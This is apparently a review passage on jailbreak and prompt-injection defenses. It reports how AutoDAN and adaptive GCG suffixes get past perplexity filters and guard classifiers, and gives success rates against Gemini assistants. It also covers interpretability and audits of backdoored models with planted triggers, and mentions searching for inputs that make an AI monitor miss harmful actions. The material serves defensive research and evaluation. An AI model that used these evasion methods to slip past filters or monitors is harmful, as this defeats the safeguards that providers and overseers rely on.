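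Alon and Kamfonas reduced the errors by training a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short, whereas suffix attacks are longer because they add text to the end of a full request. The classifier achieved an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best simple threshold. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first.

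However, the classifier may have learned features specific to these attacks, which all started from a suffix of the same length attached to a short request. If the rest of the prompt has a perplexity of 20, a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 35-token prompt to about 700, but that of a 220-token prompt to only about 35. A rule learned from short prompts may therefore not work on long ones.

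The same classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts in the test set and none of the 23 handwritten attack prompts. The handwritten prompts were ordinary prose and had perplexities typical of it.

### When the search takes the filter into account

Testing a perplexity filter on old attack prompts shows how well it works against attackers who don't know about it. An adaptive evaluation runs a new search with the filter in place, or with its rule built into the search objective.

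Jain and colleagues used penalized GCG to test perplexity filters against an attacker who knew about them. At one setting, the resulting prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffix was about as effective as no suffix. They concluded that the filter held up even against this kind of attacker, though only with the optimizers available in 2023.

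AutoDAN removed much of the reason for that confidence within months. Zhu and colleagues tested AutoDAN, GCG and penalized GCG against their filter with the threshold of 884. The table shows how often suffixes optimized on 25 requests worked on new ones. An attempt counts as a failure if the filter flagged it.

| Target model | GCG | GCG with a fluency penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 21.1% | 88.0% |
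| Guanaco-7B | 0% | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 0% | 78.7% | 95.5% |

The filter stopped every GCG suffix but did not change AutoDAN's success rate on any of the three models. AutoDAN's suffixes for Vicuna were so predictable that lowering the threshold enough to bring their success rate below 60% would also flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. The test even favored the defender in one respect, because the filter scored only the suffix, and a real defender would not know where the optimized text begins.

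A defender also cannot judge a filter by testing it on only one target model. The filter removed about three-quarters of penalized GCG's successes on Vicuna but only about a fifth on Guanaco, where the search had found more fluent suffixes.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether jailbreaking defenses can enforce any rule, using the harmless rule that a model must never write the word "purple". It is always clear whether a response breaks this rule, so any failure comes from enforcement and not from how the rule is defined. They trained three models to avoid the word, added a perplexity filter to screen the models' inputs, and tested the combination on questions that invite the word, such as what color red and blue make.

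The combination avoided the word every time, both on plain questions and on questions with GCG suffixes. When the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, the combination avoided the word 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of the time on the three models. Almost all the adapted prompts had a lower perplexity than any of the ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues note that no rule based on perplexity and length could have separated the adapted prompts from the ordinary questions. This also applies to the two-number classifier. They did not test a windowed filter, so the result is weak evidence about that design.

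A paraphrasing defense, which rewrites the prompt before the model receives it, did somewhat better but also failed, with its success rate falling from nearly 100% to between 10% and 38%. Kim and colleagues argue that any defense that examines only the input relies on a rough proxy for what it is meant to prevent, and that an attacker can look for prompts that pass the check but still produce the outcome the defense is meant to prevent.

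### Perplexity from counts of token pairs

Attacks under a perplexity limit are hard to compare if the experiments measure perplexity with different neural language models. A perplexity of 500 may be unusual for one model and common for another, so the same limit can be stricter in one experiment than in another. It is also hard to explain why a neural network assigned a low probability to a given passage.

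The token-pair limit that Boreiko and colleagues used avoids both problems. It comes from an n-gram model, one of the oldest kinds of language model. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, here a pair. The model estimates how likely token $b$ is to follow token $a$ by counting:

$$p(b \mid a) \approx \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ is followed by } b}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}$$

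If "the" occurs a million times and "the dog" 2,000 times, the estimated probability of "dog" after "the" is 0.002. A pair that never occurs would get a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite, so n-gram models usually add a small amount to every count. A window of eight tokens that each have a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. Replacing one of them with a token whose probability is one in a million raises the perplexity to about 316. If all eight are that improbable, it is a million.

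The counts don't depend on which model is under attack, and a researcher can trace a high score to particular pairs and look up where they occur. Boreiko and colleagues found that successful attacks relied on pairs that are rare or absent in real text, including some found mainly in computer code or on Reddit.

The comparison was an adaptive evaluation, since each attack searched for prompts within the filter's limit. The strongest attacks kept most of the successes they had without the filter, so relying on a loose filter is risky. Besides having a loose threshold, the filter scores only pairs of adjacent words, which is a weak test of fluency. For example, every pair in "the end of the first time in the world is a" is common, but the phrase as a whole is meaningless.

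### Filters beside classifiers

By 2025, researchers regarded perplexity filtering as an early approach. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes it as the classical guardrail, alongside newer systems that use a language model to judge the meaning of a prompt or response. In the survey *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on the same nine attacks against Llama-3-8B. The table covers some of the guards that read only the prompt and shows the share of attack prompts that each one passed as safe.

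| Guard | GCG prompts passed | Average over nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 95.8% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 70.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 59.7% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 35.2% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 28.0% |

The perplexity filter passed every prompt from the other eight attacks, which include handwritten prompts, requests in Bengali and conversations that approach the goal over several turns. It even passed most of the GCG prompts, although Jain and colleagues had caught nearly all of theirs. This may be because Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of 100 harmful requests, so a single unusual request could have made it very high.

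Guards that read the model's response are harder to compare by this measure, because a refusal contains nothing harmful to detect. A fairer measure is the share of attacks that get past both the guard and the model. That share averaged 23.7% without a guard and 23.9% with the perplexity filter, so the filter gave no overall protection. When reading responses, WildGuard lowered it to 15.8% and GuardReasoner to 14.1%. GuardReasoner did slightly better when reading prompts, at 13.5%.

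The filter added almost no delay and had the lowest false-alarm rate on a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. One version of another guard, SelfDefend, flagged 22.1% of those prompts. The filter's rate is low partly because it flags few prompts overall, and partly because it measures how predictable the text is, not what it means. A classifier that looks for dangerous meanings may flag a question about killing a computer process, but the filter has little reason to, since the question is written in predictable English.

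The classifiers did not solve the problem either. The strongest multi-turn attacks still succeeded at least 85% of the time against nearly all the guards.

Google researchers ran a similar comparison for prompt injections placed in emails and calendar invitations to make an AI assistant give away private data. Of their three automated attacks, one adds random tokens to a written instruction and keeps those that help, while the other two use language models to write and revise ordinary prose. In early tests on two versions of Gemini 1.5, a perplexity filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% caught 75% of the random-token prompts on one version and 69% on the other, but none of the prose prompts on either.

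Even if the filter catches each prompt independently with 75% probability, an attacker with 10 different prompts has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. When the researchers later tested attacks on Gemini 2.0 and scored each by its best prompt, the random-token attack succeeded 97.8% of the time despite the filter.

The next table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks on Gemini 2.0 under each of four defenses. For the first column of figures, the researchers ran the search without the defense and then tested the prompts against it. For the second, they ran the search with the defense in place.

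| Defense | What it judges | Search without the defense | Search with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Retrieved text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Retrieved text and response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Retrieved text and response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | User's request and response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The perplexity filter was the weakest of the four in both columns. The user-instruction classifier was the strongest, probably because instructions hidden in the retrieved text can't directly influence it. It checks whether the assistant's action makes sense given the user's request, without taking the retrieved text as input.

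Two of the defenses look better against the adaptive search than against the ordinary one, which seems backward. The researchers suspect that a defense can give the search a poor signal without making the system any safer. Prompts found by searching an undefended model would then work better than prompts from a search that got stuck. A defender who runs only one of the two tests may misjudge a defense, and it is safer to plan for the higher attack success rate.

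Classifiers can also raise many false alarms. On Gemini 1.5, the retrieved-data classifier flagged 82% of harmless test emails with one version of the model and 31% with the other. The emails were spam, and the researchers think they resembled the harmful content the classifier had learned to detect.

Output filters have a related weakness, because harm has no exact definition. Kim and colleagues note that blocking every response that contains "purple" would solve their problem completely, because that rule is exact. But when they used a classifier from a well-known safety benchmark to filter Llama-2's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of them.

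### How much a low score tells a defender

Zhu and colleagues' figures for Vicuna allow a rough estimate of what a defender learns when a prompt passes. By Bayes' rule, passing multiplies the odds that a prompt is a given kind of attack by

$$\frac{\text{share of those attacks that pass}}{\text{share of ordinary prompts that pass}}$$

At the threshold of 884, 90% of ordinary prompts passed. None of the successful GCG suffixes passed, so the factor for GCG is zero. About 24% of the successful suffixes from penalized GCG passed, which gives a factor of 0.27. All of the successful AutoDAN suffixes passed, which gives a factor of 1.1, so a prompt that passes is slightly more likely to be an AutoDAN attack than an unchecked prompt is.

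A low score is therefore good evidence that a prompt was not produced in one particular way, but it doesn't show what the user is asking for. A high score is ambiguous too, since an adversarial suffix, a typing error or a line of code can cause it. Jain and colleagues suggest that a provider could pass high-scoring prompts to a second defense, such as paraphrasing, which does little damage to an ordinary prompt flagged by mistake. They also suggest using the flags to look for malicious users, in which case a pattern across many prompts from one account would be stronger evidence than any single score.

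## Using fluent prompts to interpret internal features

Image priors made feature visualization practical, because pictures optimized without them were mostly noise. A fluency constraint serves the same purpose for text, but there is less evidence that it helps researchers understand a language model's internal features. Researchers have used optimized prompts to find triggers that are hard to find in ordinary text, but some of the most informative prompts were not fluent.

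### Top examples and how they mislead

A neuron is a unit in a model whose activation varies with the input. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to car bodies. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in their activations.

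Sparse autoencoders try to recover those directions. An SAE takes a vector $x$ of activations from one layer and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one latent, and a prompt search for that latent tries to maximize $z_i$. Latents tend to correspond to single concepts more closely than neurons do, but they are unlabeled. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to interpret a latent: finding the inputs that activate it most, or changing the model's activations along the latent's direction and observing the effect.

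Researchers usually search a corpus for the inputs that most strongly activate a feature. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading, using neuron 221 in BERT's last layer as an example. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a plausible explanation that failed on the other two.

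Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions in BERT's activations seemed just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes of the illusion. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of English. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to share a topic. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting results to subtle polysemanticity. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a varied dataset such as the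 Pile makes the illusion less likely, though still possible.

A prompt search does not depend on one corpus in this way, and Thompson and colleagues give this as one reason for using it. The other problems remain. Readers can still imagine patterns in optimized prompts, and a search that returns only the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly gives little information about the neuron's ordinary behavior.

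Running time also limits where a search is useful. Scanning a corpus takes about as long for thousands of features as for one. EPO, the search that keeps prompts at several levels of fluency, took about 200 seconds per feature on one GPU. At that speed, one GPU would need about 38 days for the 16,384 latents that a typical SAE finds in one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B most closely, with 60 runs of EPO from different random starts. Strong activations came almost entirely from phrases that introduce an example, including "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". These are some of the prompts:

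| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| `Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example` | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| `priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if` | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| `company-phone-number,email-address Exsample` | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| `Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example` | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| `following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,` | 8.16 | 10.16 |

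The first prompt is slightly more predictable than an average Pile passage of the same length, and it shows what the neuron responds to. Its activation is 72% of the highest in the table. A researcher who looked only at fluent prompts would have missed little about the neuron's main concept.

Other prompts revealed details that a corpus search would probably miss. The neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", which are rare enough that finding them would require scanning a large dataset. It also responds more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example" than to either phrase alone. Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present. People seldom write such combinations, so a search limited to natural text would tend to exclude this evidence.

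The label "example neuron" fits only the neuron's higher activations. Many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5, and a search for the maximum misses them. *Feature Visualization* describes the same limitation for images. A dataset can show researchers inputs from across the whole range of activations, while optimization usually produces one extreme case.

Thompson and colleagues could not easily tell what one neuron in layer 3 does, even though EPO's prompts activated it more strongly than the best corpus example, which had an activation of 4.6. The neuron seemed to respond to words for components such as "modules" and "subsystem", to the numbers in a list, and to the word "depending".

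They also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons. Requiring fluency lowered activation by very different amounts. For a neuron in layer 17, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reached 84% of the highest activation at any perplexity. The figure was 39% for a neuron in layer 2 and 6% for one in layer 7.

A fluent prompt can also leave it unclear which of its words matter. The prompt for the layer 17 neuron was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", and most of its words could plausibly belong to one topic. To find out which words a neuron depends on, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. The layer 17 neuron depended on words early in the prompt, while the layer 2 neuron depended mostly on the last few tokens.

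### Comparing search and corpus at the same fluency

An optimized prompt can activate a feature more strongly than every passage in a corpus just because it is unlike ordinary text, so a fairer comparison holds fluency fixed. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts for the "example" neuron with the 64 most activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher.

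That result did not carry over to a broader test on the residual stream, the vector of 5,120 numbers that Pythia-12B's layers read and update in turn. The researchers picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for prompts that pushed the residual stream as far as possible along each one. They compared three ways of finding these prompts: sampling 1,024 prompts of random tokens, scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile, and running EPO. Because some directions are much easier to reach than others, they measured each result in standard deviations above the average for random prompts.

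With no limit on fluency, EPO produced the highest activations. When only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, the limit used for ordinary text, the corpus scan was slightly ahead. Still, among prompts with activations within three standard deviations of the maximum, the most fluent had about the same range of cross-entropy as text from the Pile.

The "example" neuron may have done better because it was given 60 runs, and single runs varied widely. Random directions are also an odd target for interpretation, since they need not correspond to any concept. The test measures how far EPO can push a model's activations, but not how well its prompts explain them.

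### SAE latents and misleading descriptions

Thompson and colleagues left SAE latents to later work, and Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO to these latents in 2024. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable and say they activate the chosen latents.

Graham and colleagues made the test systematic in their benchmark, *ContextBench*. They selected 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to one token or a whole passage. They tested EPO, GCG, and their own two extensions of EPO, which use other language models to rewrite prompts during the search. They also asked GPT-4o to write activating text, based on each latent's top corpus examples and automatically generated description from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents.

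The table shows how often each method's strongest prompt beat the strongest text from another source. Only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 was counted. The rates appear to cover the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, since an appendix about those latents alone repeats the same figures.

| Method | Beats corpus examples | Beats GCG | Beats EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 92% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 94% | 57% |
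| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| GCG | 69% | – | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 18% | 3% |

EPO beat the corpus examples almost every time in the benchmark, whereas it had fallen slightly behind them in the residual-stream test. One reason may be that the benchmark allowed a cross-entropy of up to 9 instead of 6. Its prompts were also longer, at 36 tokens instead of 12, which gives a search more room to surround an activating phrase with predictable text.

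EPO's extensions gained most on latents that respond to many different words. A latent for a broad theme may respond most strongly to a mixture of words that no corpus passage contains, whereas there is little left to discover about a latent for a single word once the search has found that word.

The more important results for interpretation are cases where optimized prompts contradicted an existing explanation. The top corpus examples for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods found prompts mentioning famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading. The EPO methods found the number, while GPT-4o followed the description and wrote text that activated the latent only weakly.

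A prompt search can thus test a latent's description. If text that fits the description activates the latent weakly and other text activates it strongly, the description needs to change. Graham and colleagues present these as examples and do not establish how often descriptions are wrong.

### Why two benchmarks rank EPO differently

Cardoso and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking on the same model. They tested their method, ADAPT, against GCG, EPO and the beam search BEAST on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the share of latents for which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's.

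| | GCG | BEAST | EPO | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 56% | 63% | 30% |
| BEAST | 44% | – | 50% | 13% |
| EPO | 37% | 50% | – | 21% |
| ADAPT | 70% | 84% | 79% | – |

ADAPT was the strongest method by a wide margin. Among the others, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST was slightly better in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which supports ADAPT's design of starting with a beam search and then adding gradient-guided replacements.

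GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, but on only 6% in Graham and colleagues' *ContextBench*. The two benchmarks differ mainly in which prompts they count. Cardoso and colleagues compare raw activations whether or not the prompt is readable. *ContextBench* discards prompts outside a set fluency range, which removes about 60% of GCG's output and 10% of EPO's.

Suppose GCG finds one prompt with an activation of 40 and a cross-entropy of 11, and another with an activation of 15 and a cross-entropy of 8.5, while EPO finds one with an activation of 30 and a cross-entropy of 7. GCG ranks higher on raw activation, by 40 to 30, but EPO ranks higher, by 30 to 15, if we count only prompts within the fluency range, which excludes GCG's first prompt. Both rankings are correct, since the first compares how strongly each method can activate the feature with any prompt,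 and the second compares how strongly it can do so with a sufficiently fluent one.

The fluency range does not fully explain EPO's advantage over GCG. Even when Graham and colleagues included all the prompts, EPO's activations averaged 3.3 times a reference activation taken from the corpus, while GCG's averaged 2.2 times. Graham and colleagues also ran GCG as a version of EPO with one prompt slot, and gave EPO eight. If every slot produces the same number of candidates, EPO tested eight times as many in each round.

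Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six prompts to optimize independently and reported the best. EPO also kept six prompts, but it uses them for different trade-offs between activation and fluency, and they tend to become variations of one prompt. The researchers acknowledge that this resembles comparing one GCG search with the best of six. That can make a large difference. If a single GCG run had a 25% chance of beating EPO, the best of six independent runs would beat it 82% of the time.

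The two benchmarks also define activation differently. *ContextBench* uses the highest activation at any token in the prompt, while Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last token. Such choices can reverse the ranking of methods. When Graham and colleagues optimized and scored the average activation over all tokens instead of the highest, GCG beat EPO on 68% of latents, even within the fluency range. They consider the highest activation the better target, partly because Neuronpedia selects its examples by highest activation.

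### Does fluency make a prompt easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues question whether feature visualization needs a fluency constraint. Unlike an attacker, who may need fluent text to get past a filter, a researcher studying a latent has no filter to avoid. In their tests, larger fluency penalties on GCG only lowered activations, so the main remaining benefit of the constraint would be to exclude prompts that activate the latent in ways no one can understand.

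To test this, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, compared prompts from GCG, GCG with a penalty weight of 1.0, and ADAPT on 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation, the top corpus examples and the three prompts in random order. A rating of 1 meant the prompt had no discernible pattern, 3 meant the pattern made sense given the explanation but was not clear from the prompt alone, and 5 meant the pattern was obvious and matched the corpus examples. The raters' agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

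The penalty did not significantly change the ratings, and seemed only to narrow their spread slightly. ADAPT's prompts rated significantly higher than those from both versions of GCG. For GCG without a penalty, activation relative to the best corpus example correlated with the rating at 0.645, so it accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. Prompts with higher activation than the best corpus example were almost always interpretable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations.

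These results suggest that a researcher with a fixed computing budget should try to raise activation before improving fluency. A gibberish prompt can be informative because its individual tokens are still readable. In the last prompt for the "example" neuron, the word "example" stands out from the fragments around it. Removing noise from an optimized image helps more than making a prompt fluent, because the noise covers the whole image and hides the pattern underneath.

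However, the correlation does not show that higher activation causes clarity, because some latents are both easy to activate and easy to interpret. If a latent responds to one distinctive word, a search that finds the word will get a high activation and a high clarity rating. Fluency might matter more for latents that respond to tone, grammar or the course of an argument, which scattered words cannot convey.

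The test of the penalty was also narrow. It used only one weight, 1.0, and 50 of the 60 latents came from the last three layers. Activations tend to be large there, so the penalty may have had little influence. ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, which grows during the search, so its high ratings do not show that fluency is useless.

The rating scale is also limited because the raters, who already had an explanation and examples, judged whether a prompt agreed with what researchers knew about the latent. A clear pattern in another language could get at most a 4, so "ejemplo" would score lower than "for example", although researchers could learn something from it that English examples do not show. The corrected descriptions in *ContextBench* would be hard to detect with this scale.

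### How far the comparison with images holds

The case for image priors is weaker than the best-known pictures suggest. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested whether optimized images help people predict what an image model will do. Participants studied images that strongly activated one of the model's features, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

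People were right 82% of the time with images optimized using the priors from *Feature Visualization*, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs from a dataset, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster and more confidently. Photographs also did better when participants had only one reference image, by 73% to 65%. Experts did no better than lay people.

The new images were also photographs, which probably made photographs easier to match. Borowski and colleagues chose them because people usually need to understand a model's response to natural inputs. The experiment had no condition with unregularized images, so it doesn't measure how much the priors contributed. It shows that a readable visualization can be less informative than a good set of dataset examples.

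A similar experiment with text would give better evidence than ratings. People would study fluent prompts, gibberish prompts or corpus passages for a latent, and then predict which of two new passages activates it more. Some of the new passages would have to be unlike the corpus examples, because optimized prompts are supposed to help in those cases.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection. They built a six-unit circuit into an image model so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs, but feature visualization of that unit produced a picture of something else, such as a donut. The circuit includes a classifier that separates photographs from optimized images with 99.5% accuracy and switches the unit's behavior based on the type of image. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the model's accuracy on photographs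 fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Few models will contain such a circuit, but Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks and found that optimized images mostly pass through different units than natural images do. An optimized image may therefore activate the chosen unit without showing how the network normally activates it. Gibberish prompts may have the same problem, since they too are easy to distinguish from natural inputs. A fluency constraint makes optimized prompts harder to distinguish by perplexity, but it doesn't guarantee that the model processes them as it processes natural text.

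Fluency can also bring back the misleading correlations that optimization was meant to avoid. A fluency penalty favors prompts with words that usually accompany the cause of an activation, even if those words don't affect the feature. Suppose a latent responds only to "leash". A fluent prompt will probably also mention a dog, and a reader might conclude that the latent responds to dogs. Replacing each word in turn, as Thompson and colleagues did, would show that "dog" makes no difference.

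Optimization has a clearer advantage when a researcher wants an input that a corpus is unlikely to contain. Cardoso and colleagues looked for prompts that activate two latents at the same token, using an objective from Shabalin and colleagues. If the activations are $a$ and $b$, the objective is

$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

The score strongly favors balanced activations. Two activations of 5 score 5,120, while 9 and 1 score about 3,260, and 10 and 0 score only 10. For one latent that responds to the Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, the search produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet first unveiled", which combines a Marvel character's surname with the word "magnet". The full prompt was not fluent, but the phrase makes both concepts easy to recognize. Some pairs of latents could not be combined because each latent responds only to its own narrow set of tokens.

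## Whether fluent prompts are realistic

A fluent prompt found by search shows that some predictable text brings out the behavior, but an auditor usually wants to know whether the model would behave that way when people use it. Graham and colleagues built *ContextBench* partly because they expect fluent inputs to be more likely in deployment, but the benchmark does not test that expectation.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

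A fluency penalty measures only whether a prompt is predictable, meaning that the scoring model gives its tokens high probabilities. A prompt is readable if a person can tell what it means, and it fits its context if it makes sense beside the text around it. It is likely in deployment if the model will receive something like it from users, documents or other software.

The table gives rough judgments of how these properties apply to four invented messages, each sent to a cooking assistant midway through a conversation about baking bread.

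| Message | Predictable | Readable | Fits the conversation | Likely in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ab ab ab ab`, repeated 40 times | Yes | No | No | No |
| The committee will meet again on Thursday. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Please list the steps again in reverse alphabetical order. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| how long proof dogh in frige 2nd rise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A fluency penalty would steer a search away from the misspelled question, even though that question is the only one of the four that a cooking assistant is likely to receive.

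The likelihood of seeing a prompt in deployment also has to be judged for groups of prompts, because almost any exact wording is improbable. A 20-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of $20^{-20}$, or about $10^{-26}$. A service that received a billion 20-token prompts a day would be very unlikely to receive that exact one in a century. The prompt matters to an auditor only as an example of a larger group with the same effect, and its perplexity does not show how large that group is.

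The scoring model's probabilities may also be a poor guide to which prompts an assistant will receive. They reflect the scoring model's training data, much of it from the web, while an assistant built into a company's software might receive thousands of error logs and hardly any prose.

### Bad contexts that are not jailbreaks

Suppose a coding assistant writes safe code in every test but would insert a security flaw in a related situation that the tests don't cover. Graham and colleagues call inputs that bring out such behavior "bad contexts." The auditor starts from the harmless situation and tries to find the bad one.

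The problem is hard but concrete, because an auditor can test a candidate input by running the model and looking at the output. When an auditor tries to get a model to reveal what it knows, by contrast, there may be no way to confirm the answer. Among other uses, a working method would let an auditor search for a signal that makes an AI monitor overlook a harmful action by the system it monitors.

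The main objection is that a strong enough search can make a language model produce almost any text. Gibberish prompts found by GCG have made chat models reproduce the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, but this does not mean that the models have a hidden tendency to do so. If every such prompt counts as a bad context, then every model has bad contexts, and an auditor learns little from finding one.

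Requiring fluency does not remove the objection. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Roughly $10^{26}$ of them would have a perplexity near 20, if we treat perplexity as the number of equally likely choices at each position. The same calculation gives about $3 \times 10^{19}$ ordinary sentences of 15 tokens, so fluent prompts outnumber the sentences one might want to elicit by about three million to one. A search therefore still has many fluent prompts to choose from, although the count doesn't prove that every sentence has a fluent prompt that produces it.

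One reply is that auditors should look for bad contexts that are not jailbreaks, meaning situations in which the model misbehaves without anyone pushing it to. The distinction seems meaningful but is hard to make precise.

A definition based on inputs could admit only plausible prompts, such as those with low perplexity. It would include jailbreaks written in good English and exclude a bad context that happened to contain an error log. A definition based on outputs could require the model to misbehave over a long stretch of text, so that a single bad sentence would not count. But a strong jailbreak can also cause a long run of bad outputs, even in a model that would never start one in response to ordinary inputs.

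Both definitions leave open which inputs are ordinary. An auditor would have to decide which users and documents count as non-adversarial, and how improbable a situation must be before it can be ignored. Whether an output is misbehavior also depends on the instructions. A novelist who asks for a villain's speech is an ordinary user, and the model does not misbehave by writing it, but a judge that read only the speech might conclude that it did.

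### Changing the end of a story

Two tasks in *ContextBench* show how far a search's results can be from what its user intended. The first, the story task, uses 100 handwritten stories. The method rewrites one sentence in a story to make a target word more likely at the end.

GPT-4o did best when it was told the target word and asked for a suitable sentence. Among outputs in the benchmark's fluency range, it shifted the prediction further than EPO on 87.5% of the stories. It also beat EPO-Assist, which has GPT-4o rewrite EPO's prompts without knowing the target, on 83.3%. A capable writing model can work out what would change a story's ending without using gradients, if a person could guess it from the story.

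EPO beat sentences written by people on 76.6% of the stories, but the average shift was almost the same (1.80 for EPO and 1.78 for people). EPO had 374 outputs in the fluency range and people had 67, so part of EPO's lead may come from having more outputs to choose from.

In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it either "sound" or "rash". The target word was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO replaced the middle sentence with `Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache`. Shingles causes a skin rash, so this sentence makes "rash" more likely through its medical meaning. It shows that the model associates "rash" with illness, but not what would lead the model to call a policy hasty.

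Readable edits can also be shortcuts. In another story, the model predicts "secure" after the sentence "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system". EPO added "however" at the end, and the prediction changed to "vulnerable". The edit barely affects how the sentence reads, but it gives no reason why the house would be unsafe.

Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand for such shortcuts. The most common was putting the target word into the sentence, which EPO and GCG each did in 8 stories and EPO-Assist did in 2. Double meanings and added conjunctions were rare. Rejecting any candidate that contains the target word would remove the most common shortcut, but it would not have caught the shingles sentence.

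### Looking for a planted trigger

The second task uses models with a planted trigger, so the correct phrase is known. Graham and colleagues trained three copies of a small Gemma model to answer science questions incorrectly whenever a certain phrase appeared. The phrases were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". A search method had to find the phrase using only a target that rewarded wrong answers.

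EPO recovered the one-word trigger in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. With about 50 prompts evaluated per method, the difference is roughly one prompt, which is too small to rank the two. Neither method recovered a longer phrase, although the longer phrases are all readable, ordinary English.

Longer trigger phrases are hard to find because part of a phrase may have no effect on its own. Suppose the model answers incorrectly only when the prompt contains "blooming flower". Adding "blooming" alone doesn't change the search's score, so the next replacement may remove it. To find the full phrase, the search would have to keep "blooming" by luck until it tried "flower" in the next position.

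With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a search that tests 12,800 random replacements has about a 23% chance of trying any particular token. The chance that a random pair of neighboring tokens is the right one is 1 in 2.5 billion. A fluency penalty barely improves these odds, because many other two-token phrases are just as fluent. Gradients help only if the model already responds a little to an incomplete phrase.

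A search can also produce the behavior without the trigger. Some of EPO's prompts made the model answer incorrectly by adding a confusing second question or by giving it a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. Another was an unfinished sentence about the strength of Japanese women, with no obvious connection to the trigger or to science. An auditor who didn't know the planted phrase could easily have mistaken that sentence for a real finding about the model.

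In another model, the trigger was any system log suggesting that the model was being audited. EPO failed here as well. Whenever GPT-4o compared an EPO prompt with three real triggers, it picked out the EPO prompt.

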